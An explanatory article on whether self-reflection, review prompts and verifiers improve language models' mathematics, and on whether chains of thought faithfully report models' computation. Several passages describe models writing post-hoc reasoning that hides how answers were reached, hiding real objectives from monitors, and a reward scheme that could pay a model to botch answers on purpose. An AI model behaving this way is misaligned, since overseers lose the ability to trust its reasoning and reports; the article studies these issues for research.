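# Self-reflection, metacognitive prompting and verifiers: better solutions and unfaithful reasoning in language models

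## What is the difference between a better solution and a faithful one?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*. Users can elicit these steps by requesting them directly ("think step by step") or by providing worked examples, and developers can train the model to write them by rewarding it for doing so. Models often solve more problems this way, because the steps split a problem into smaller parts whose results the model then combines.

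A chain of thought also looks like an explanation, and many people use it as one. An explanation should report how the model arrived at its answer, whereas a solution only needs to be right. A method can therefore make solutions right more often without making them better reports of that process.

A *reasoning model* is one whose developers trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces many attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model earns its reward when a checker confirms its final answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the general training objective as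 the expected sum of the rewards at every token. If the only reward comes at the last token, the sum shrinks to

E[R(x, y)]

where x is the problem, y is everything the model wrote, and R is, in the simplest case, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. R then depends on y only through the final answer. A solution that stumbles to the right number through nonsense earns as much as a clean derivation, and the computation inside the network does not enter the formula at all.

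Three families of methods aim at better solutions. In *self-reflection*, a model reviews its own answer or steps, either in response to a prompt or unprompted within its chain of thought. *Metacognitive prompting* has a model plan, monitor and judge its own thinking in set stages that imitate metacognition, people's ability to reflect on and evaluate their own thoughts. A *verifier* is a model or program that scores or checks a proposed solution, so a system can pick the best of several attempts or reward the good ones in training. An *outcome verifier* judges the whole solution, usually by whether its final answer is right, while a *process reward model* scores each written step.

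### Four properties of a written solution

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use a school problem as their example: find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought, slightly shortened, runs like this:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides, and the hypotenuse, c, is still missing.
2. By Pythagoras, c² = 5² + 12² = 25 + 144 = 169.
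3. So c = √169 = 13 cm.
4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Anyone with an answer key can confirm that the answer is correct. *Validity* is stricter, because it requires the written steps to be correct and to support the conclusion. It doesn't depend on what the model computed, so a teacher marking the four lines can judge it from the page alone.

*Causal dependence* holds when changing the written steps changes the model's answer. For example, an experimenter could replace 13 with 14 in line 3 and let the model continue from there. An answer of 31 would show that the model used the line, and an answer of 30 would suggest that it did not. A *decorative step* is one that can be changed with little effect on the answer.

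*Faithfulness* is how accurately the written reasoning describes the computation that produced the answer. The usual definition predates chains of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a strictly faithful one will probably never be found, and in practice an explanation needs to be faithful enough for its purpose. Causal dependence is one part of faithfulness. Nobody can observe the whole directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can produce different results.

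A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer because the model computes each new token from all the preceding text, including both the question and its own reasoning steps. The final answer can therefore draw on the steps or directly on the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these as two paths, one from the prompt through the reasoning chain to the answer, and a shortcut directly from the prompt to the answer. In this framework, a chain is faithful only if it contains the information the answer needs, it plays a causal role in producing the answer, and there is no shortcut.

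### One triangle, three solutions

Suppose a model writes the four lines above and works as they describe. It computes 169 from the squares, takes the root, writes 13, and uses the written 13 when it adds the sides. We call this the derived solution. It is correct and valid, the answer depends on the steps, and the steps are a fair report of the computation.

Now suppose another model has seen the 5-12-13 triangle, a common textbook example, many times in training. Its internal activations, the numbers passing through the network, already settle on 30 while it processes the question, and it then writes the same four lines. A teacher would give this recalled solution full marks. But if an experimenter changed the 13 to 14, the model would still answer 30, because its answer does not depend on any of the four lines. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information such as the coming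 answer from internal activations, might detect the 30 before the model writes line 1. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) argues that comparing a model's chain with the true chain cannot distinguish real stepwise reasoning from an explanation after the fact. Its stronger definition of faithfulness therefore requires altering a step and observing the effect on the result.

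The patched solution also comes from Barez and colleagues, who use it to illustrate an error pattern seen in real models. The chain gives the hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 when adding up the three sides, and never flags or corrects the 16. The final answer of 30 is right, but following the text literally would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. So the text is invalid, and the 13 came from a computation it doesn't report.

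All three solutions end at 30, so a correct answer is poor evidence of faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent association, across datasets and models, between its measure of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right. A solution's validity is no better as evidence, because the derived and recalled solutions are the same text.

Causal dependence is stronger evidence of faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient either. Suppose the model recalls 13 (rather than 30) from memory, writes out the squares in line 2 anyway, and then adds up the sides using the written 13. Changing that 13 now changes the answer. The answer is right, the steps are valid, and the answer depends on what the model wrote, but line 2 still misrepresents where the 13 came from. Barez and colleagues distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful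 one, which also has to include the other computations that mattered. They still count a causal chain as an improvement, because the reader at least sees steps that contributed to the answer.

In a long chain, a reasoning model often states an answer and keeps writing. An answer stated before the final one is a *candidate answer*. The text after it may be a check that could still change the result, or it may have no effect.

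### Does a faithful solution have to be right?

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. It must be procedurally sound, with steps that follow the standards of correct reasoning. It must be causally relevant; a statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. And it must be complete, disclosing all the relevant causes of the conclusion, though it need not describe every internal operation. In one of their examples, the triangle prompt includes a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 cm as its final answer without mentioning the hint, which leaves the chain of thought incomplete.

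Soundness fits poorly with the other two. Suppose a model computes the hypotenuse by adding the legs, writes exactly that (17 cm), and answers 34 cm. The mathematics is wrong, but the report is accurate. This chain is unfaithful under the 2025 definition, though many other authors would call it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, so they reject using human-provided correct answers to judge faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on models that combine images and text, also warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the right argument for the task.

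Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since moved most of the way towards this view. Their revised paper lists four conditions, splitting the causal requirement into relevance (each step matters) and dependence (the conclusion rests on the reasoning). They concede that soundness "is not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The same section then calls all four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the concession, and the concession seems the better position. Checking soundness is still useful as a way to spot warning signs. When a chain contains an error but the answer is right anyway, as in the patched solution, the text alone gives a reader good reason to suspect that some unwritten computation produced the answer.

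Other papers use "faithfulness" even more broadly. *FACT-E* (2026) defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, which is validity. A paper can therefore report a gain in "faithfulness" when only the mathematics has improved.

Many papers treat a model's chain of thought as an account of how the model works without testing whether it is. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv whose abstracts mention chain of thought, dated April 2024 to June 2025, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort them. It classed 244 (24.4%) as both building chain of thought into a model or dataset and presenting it as making the system interpretable. A hand check of 100 papers agreed with GPT-4o in 83% of cases. For the revised version of their paper, Barez and colleagues instead counted papers whose method or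 safety argument would fail if the chains were unfaithful. That gave 217 papers (21.7%), with a false-positive rate of 14.3% in the hand check. Between the two versions, the share for papers on autonomous systems fell from 63% (17 of 27) to 38% (14 of 37). A fair estimate of the overall share is between a fifth and a quarter, but the figures for single fields rest on too few papers to be very reliable.

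### Why the difference matters

Faithfulness hardly matters to someone who only wants the perimeter. A reader can check a valid derivation line by line without knowing how anyone found it, just as mathematicians accept proofs whose published order has little to do with how they were discovered. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a similar case in medicine. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying from similar training examples and then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They worry, though, that doctors would come to trust the system too much, and that it could have systematic errors visible only in its actual computation.

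A reader can't tell from a valid derivation alone how the model will handle a different problem. If the legs are changed to 7 cm and 11 cm, the hypotenuse becomes √170, about 13.04 cm, and textbooks don't drill this triangle. A model that derived its earlier solution should cope, because it ran the procedure that its text describes. One that recalled the solution may or may not, and its text isn't evidence either way. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) base a definition of faithfulness on this idea. They take a factor that the chain of thought presents as decisive, change it in the prompt, and check whether the chain explains the difference between the model's old and new behaviour. The score is 0 if it does and −1 if it does not, and they suggest using such scores to train models as well as to measure faithfulness.

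*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour, and it only partly overlaps with faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors. Conversely, Barez and colleagues accept that a chain reporting only part of the computation can still help a monitor, as long as it contains some sign of malicious intent.

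People also give plausible but inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, so one could object that this standard is too strict. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs face cross-examination against documents and licences, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in a way nobody may inspect a person's thoughts. They add that training can push a model to keep its real objectives out of the text. This last reply is the strongest because it concerns something developers do to models, by accident or on purpose.

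In the triangle example, the derived and recalled solutions are identical, so a verifier that receives only the text must give them the same score. Methods that improve solutions by selecting or rewarding the higher-scoring one therefore cannot favour the derived solution. Barez and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a model might check its confidence in each step, modelled on human metacognition, but warned that this check would miss a model that settles on its answer early and fits the reasoning to it afterwards. They wrote that detecting this probably requires tests that alter the chain and record whether the answer changes, or a mechanism that commits the model to its reasoning before it answers.

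## Does asking a model to review its own answer improve its mathematics?

In the simplest kind of self-reflection, which needs no training, a user asks the model to check its answer and keeps whatever it returns. On mathematics, the models of 2023 gained almost nothing from this and often got worse, because they rarely found their own errors and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Developers have since trained models to review better, but a review is only worthwhile if it helps more than using the same computation for new attempts at the problem.

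### Answer, critique, revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop using one model and three prompts. The first prompt asks for an answer. The second presents the problem and the answer and asks for feedback that identifies the faulty passage and suggests a concrete fix. The third asks for a revised answer and includes all the earlier answers and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The feedback and revision steps repeat up to four times, or until the model judges that the answer needs no further change.

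*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's review corrects its answer but misidentifies the error. Christina invites 16 friends, expects a quarter of them not to come, and so needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first took a quarter off the guest list and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and $18. When asked to find problems with this answer, it recalculated and got the correct 12 bags and $24. But the model wrongly identified the figure of 0.75 bags per guest as the error, though that figure comes from the problem and the actual mistake was applying the reduction for absent guests twice.

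Repairs like this were rare. Madaan and colleagues used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions, to test mathematics. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, while ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%, gains of about three questions each. On the six other tasks, which included rewriting dialogue and speeding up code, gains ranged from 3.6 to 49.2 points.

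Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to error detection. A solution can read well even when a single line makes it wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. They also examined 35 failures from mathematics and code by hand. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed a bad fix. Only 6% came from a poor revision after good feedback.

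Some of the large gains on other tasks are also less impressive than they look. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues did not clearly tell it to include all of them in the first prompt, but asked in the feedback prompt which ones were missing. They reported that ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the full instruction into the first prompt and got 81.8% before any review. Adding the review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

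In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads the most recent reflections, usually one to three, before trying again. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 points on household tasks in a text-based world, 20 points on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and up to 11 points on Python programming. They included no mathematics benchmark.

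### Letting the correct answer decide when to stop

On the Wikipedia questions, Shinn and colleagues had the evaluator compare each answer with the reference answer, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. The model never saw the reference answers, but because it didn't retry questions it had got right, it couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues showed how much it matters whether a reference answer is used to stop the revisions. They took their GSM8K prompts from Kim, Baldi and McAleer, who had reported a gain of about 7 points. In one condition, the loop ended as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

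| Model | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopped by the reference answer | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | not tested | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The GPT-3.5 figures cover the full test set. The figures for the other three models come from 200 questions each, so GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers. That is a small sample, but all four models scored lower after reviewing their answers.

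The wording of the request affects the size of the loss. The prompt in the gift-bag example tells the model to find problems, which implies that there are some. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day spends $75 on them in 30 days. Given the same prompt, it then responded that it had made a mistake in its calculation. With a neutral request to verify the answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo got only one fewer question right out of 200 after one round, while Llama-2's accuracy still fell from 62.0% to 58.0%, and then to 41.5% after a second round. None of the prompts Huang and colleagues tried improved accuracy.

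The same pattern appears in the appendix of *Self-Refine*. When Madaan and colleagues let the model revise only wrong answers, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 76.2%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. In the main text they describe the gain as more than 5 points, but only GPT-3.5 came close, with a gain of 4.8.

A user who already has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer. Under this stopping rule, a model that ignored its own critique and tried again would also score higher, because some of its second attempts would be correct.

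### When does a review pay?

Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Of the right answers, a share 1 − d survives. Of the wrong ones, a share c becomes right. So

accuracy after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p leaves the gain, (1 − p)c − pd, which is positive only when

p < c / (c + d)

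With a fairly careful reviewer (c = 0.20, d = 0.02), a model that starts at 0.50 accuracy rises to 0.59, but one that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.941, even though the reviewer is ten times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. The break-even point is 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91. Above it, right answers outnumber wrong ones by so much that the reviewer breaks more answers than it fixes.

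This explains the results in both conditions of Huang and colleagues' experiment. Stopping the review once the answer matches the reference sets d to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without that stopping rule, c had to be more than 21 times d for GPT-4's accuracy to rise, because at 95.5% it had about 21 right answers for every wrong one.

The same condition applies to further rounds of review. If c and d stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards c/(c + d), whether it starts above or below that value. In the example, the weaker model goes from 0.50 to 0.59 to 0.66, and the stronger one from 0.95 to 0.941 to 0.934. In practice c probably falls, since the model fixes the easier errors first.

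### Training a model to correct itself

If c and d are the problem, training might change them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model answers once, is told there might be an error but not whether the answer was right, and answers again.

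Kumar and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. One version, based on a method called STaR, used the model's own successful revisions and cases where a right answer stayed right. Another, Pair-SFT, matched wrong solutions with right ones. Both taught the model to change very little. When they added pairs of right answers to Pair-SFT, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.Yet a model trained on a fixed set of old mistakes also got better at repairing those mistakes but worse at repairing its own new ones.

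Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the second problem, because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't solve the first. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and leaving it unchanged. It tends to learn the latter, so it doesn't learn to correct itself.

Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written. The model therefore has to learn to improve on ordinary first attempts. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, is

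r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Two right answers earn 2 and two wrong ones earn 0. A repair earns 1 + α, and spoiling a right answer earns 1 − α, which is negative when α exceeds 1. With such an α a repair pays more than being right twice, so a model could in principle profit from botching its first answer on purpose. The results show no sign of that, as first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with the bonus and without it.

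Kumar and colleagues report the answers that changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, as shares of all problems. Dividing the first figure by the share of answers that were initially wrong gives c, and dividing the second by the share that were initially right gives d. The break-even point for each method can then be calculated from c and d.

| Method | First answer | After review | c | d | Break-even p |
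|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 46% |
| STaR | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 58% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 62% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

SCoRe mainly reduced d, the share of right answers that the model made wrong when it reviewed them. This share fell from three in ten before training to about one in forty after it. The repair rate rose much less, and the trained model still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong answers.

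The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 15.6 points, the difference between a loss of 11.2 and a gain of 4.4. A user who asks for the review would get the 4.4-point gain. On the 500 test problems, the review corrected 29 answers and spoiled 7, a split too uneven to be chance. In an ablation that makes for a harder comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for single answers only, and it got 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's 64.4% is 2.6 points better but requires two answers instead of one.

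### Can't correct, or doesn't?

A low c has two possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge to see the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" when a user writes it and carries on when its own reply contains it, ignorance can't be the reason. Tsui defines the blind spot as

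1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Over 14 open-source models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models recovered from their "own" errors only about a third as often as from a user's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a newer closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning sets contain almost no examples of self-correction, and training on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Texts written by reasoning models contain many such examples, which is relevant to the checks those models write unprompted.

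These results suggest that the old complaint that models can't judge their own work is too broad. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence against it in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They introduced errors into the chains of thought of several open-weight models, and the models often corrected them within the same response, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment. Models not trained to produce long chains of thought did this too.

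However, neither experiment shows that asking a model to review its own answer works. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed themselves, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot also concerns only answers that contain an error, so it is evidence about c but not d. A model that objects more readily to a user's work might also object to correct work, so pasting a model's answer back in as one's own to get a sharper critique could raise both c and d.

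*Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated loop with a single round of reflection. An analyser model reads a batch of failed questions along with their correct answers, sorts them by type and topic, and writes advice that is added to the prompt for later questions. The method differs from a model checking its own work because it needs an answer key for the practice questions. On MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems, GPT-3.5 scored 52.9% with a plain chain of thought and 57.5% with Self-Refine. Adding a concise version of the advice to Self-Refine raised its score to 60.5%.

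Self-Refine appears to help on mathematics here, which fits the gain condition, since a model that starts near 50% has many wrong answers to correct. But in the same comparison, it lowered GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.8% to 48.8%.

GPT-3.5 was already old when Hou and colleagues used it, and none of these experiments measures c and d for a requested review on a frontier model of 2026. Such a model may well be a much better reviewer, but there is also less room for improvement on problems it mostly solves. At 98% accuracy, c must be more than 49 times d for a review to raise accuracy.

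### Review against a majority vote

A review also has to improve accuracy more than other uses of the same computation. The standard comparison is *self-consistency*, in which the model solves the problem several times independently and the most common final answer is used. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, and it doesn't require judging any of the solutions.

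One round of review in Huang and colleagues' set-up takes three calls to the model, for the answer, the critique and the revision. It moved GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 75.1% on GSM8K. With an earlier version of the same model, three independent answers and a vote went from 76.7% to 82.5%. Calls are only a rough measure of cost, since a critique has to process the earlier text too, but that makes review look worse. (If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, at least two of three answers would be right 86% of the time. The real figure is lower because some questions trip the model up again and again.)

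Huang and colleagues compared *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with voting over the same number of responses. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%. They conclude that debate gains from pooling several answers, as voting does, and that the criticism adds nothing. Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred one refined output to all four unrefined ones, but preference is a poor guide to whether a mathematical answer is correct.

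A good reviewer can help when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time, which voting can't fix. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16, having the model review each one once, and then voting raised it by 10.5. The 10.5-point gain depends on a reviewer that turns about 2% of right answers wrong. At the untrained model's rate, the reviews would turn three in ten of the right solutions wrong before the vote.

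## What do reasoning models gain from the checking they write unprompted?

Reasoning models review their work even when nobody asks them to. Their chains of thought are full of passages that begin "wait" or "let me double-check", and it's tempting to give these passages the credit for the models' high scores. So far the measurements support a smaller role. Most of what a reasoning model writes after it first states an answer confirms that answer, and the extra text adds between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy on mathematics. Training a model on text that contains such checks helps too, but mainly because the model's first answer is then right more often. (All of this concerns accuracy, not whether such passages influence or reflect the model's computation.)

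### The "aha moment"

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model. Developers usually fine-tune a base model, which has only learned to continue text, on example answers before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage and rewarded its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, for accuracy and for keeping to a set format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), responses grew longer and scores rose during training, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model became able to reconsider what it had written. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes the model as writing, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment".

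Language models can write passages that check their own work before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 questions from MATH, and nearly all of the models wrote such passages. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, broke off one solution with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found the ability even earlier. Its experiments gave partly trained models a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, and found models recovering from it throughout pre-training.

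R1-Zero writes self-reflective passages more often than its base model does. To see whether these passages go with better answers, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the responses that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Question difficulty can't explain this result, because the comparison is within each question. But this is only weak evidence against a benefit, since reflective responses were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions. Liu and colleagues conclude only that self-reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and say it may help the model explore during training.

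They offer another explanation for the growing length. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used, samples a group of responses to each question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then divides a response's effect on training by the response's length. A wrong response has a negative score, so spreading the penalty over 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 halves the penalty on each token. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and length can grow without any improvement in reasoning.

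*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning to base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from 10.8% to 91.4% (its base model does badly with the prompt format used) and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Models usually pick up the word from training data, and 13 of 14 models adopted it after fine-tuning on reasoning models' text. Reinforcement learning can then make it more frequent, as in OLMo-3, where it went from about 5 to about 13 uses per thousand tokens.

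Models can therefore make large gains without using the word, though they may still need to check their work. Liu and colleagues found "double-check" and "recheck" in the output of Qwen2.5 base models, the family used in many of Kou and colleagues' runs. A model can also redo a calculation without using any such word.

### After the first candidate answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether checks changed anything by tracking the models' answers, since counting words can't show this. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five benchmarks: two years of AIME (an American competition for strong high-school students), AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500.

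OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read each problem with its line-numbered chain of thought and listed every line that contained a candidate answer. Its instructions were to recognise any value that answers the question or is one trivial step away, without solving the problem or judging the answer. For example, if the question asks for m + n where the result has the form m√n, a line ending in 36√2 counts as the candidate 38. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they reviewed. A rule-based program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

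Kang and colleagues treat the text between two successive candidate answers as one reflection. They call a reflection confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective.

Even a perfect checker would confirm most first answers if four out of five were right, so a high confirmation rate isn't a fault in itself. Accuracy before and after the extra text is more informative. The first two columns below are averages over the five benchmarks, and the others are calculated from the paper's figures.

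| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Net reduction in errors | Share of tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
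| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |

Kang and colleagues report that the extra checking raises accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and uses 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, although the token counts in their appendix give the slightly lower percentages shown here. They call the gain limited, but for a model that is already right four times out of five, 3.5 points means almost a fifth fewer errors. None of the eight models had a lower average after the extra checking, whereas in 2023, asking models to review their answers often lowered accuracy.

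Cutting the reasoning off early gives a similar estimate of what the checking adds. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. When a second small model decided from the question alone whether to allow up to three candidates, accuracy was 81.8% and Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens.

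Some of the gain may come from restating answers rather than from better mathematics. Averaged over the eight models, the gain is about 6 points on Olympiad Bench but only 0.6 on AIME 2024. AIME answers are whole numbers, while some Olympiad Bench answers are expressions, which a model can write in several ways. A later candidate answer might give the same result as an earlier one, but in a form that the checking program accepts.

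Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found the same in a different set of solutions. After giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections changed only the format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

### Can later solutions do harm?

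Reasoning models often solve a problem a second or third time by another route. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that these later solutions do more harm than good. They compared the first solution with the later ones for five models, leaving out cases in which both were right. Among the remaining cases on AIME 2025, 13.0% to 18.8% went from right to wrong, 4.3% to 7.1% went from wrong to right, and the rest were wrong both times.

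Jiang and colleagues' results conflict with Kang and colleagues', even for the same model and benchmark. On AIME 2025, Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.9% at its first candidate answer to 70.8% at its final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues found nearly three times as many spoiled answers as repaired ones. One possible reason is that a model can write a bad alternative solution and still submit its first answer. Comparing solutions would count that as harm, but comparing the first answer with the final one would not. Users receive the final answer, so Kang and colleagues' figures are the better guide to accuracy.

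*FoE* claims in its title that the first solution is the best, but this also depends on a generous definition of "best". The headline figure of 93.7% includes cases where the later solutions were also correct but produced more errors when Jiang and colleagues regenerated the answers from earlier points in the text.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the checks fail because they are shallow. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, four of them kinds of reflection. The most common kind, *self-monitoring*, is looking back over the work for errors. The three rarer kinds are working out what caused an error, considering what would have happened under a different choice, and deciding how to change the strategy. In one of the rare successes, DeepSeek-R1 found that its triangle was smaller than a region inside it, worked out that the coordinates came from a drawing that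 wasn't to scale, and started over.

To test whether richer reflection helps, Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each solution off after the first wrong answer and used worked examples to prompt the model for the three rarer kinds of reflection. This corrected the answer in 43 cases (69%).

That is a high repair rate, but every case began with a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the same prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also report no control in which the models simply tried again.

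Newer models may check themselves better. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the more recent MiniMax-M2, they found that self-monitoring was associated with correct answers, which it had not been in the earlier models. But deeper kinds of reflection were still uncommon.

### Why training on checks helps anyway

Kang and colleagues tested whether checks are useful as training material even if they rarely change the answer. They took solutions in which the correct answer appeared more than six times as a candidate, cut each one at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the model that wrote it finish from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Examples with more candidates are longer, so the set with six candidates per example covered 3,405 questions, while the set with one covered 6,754.

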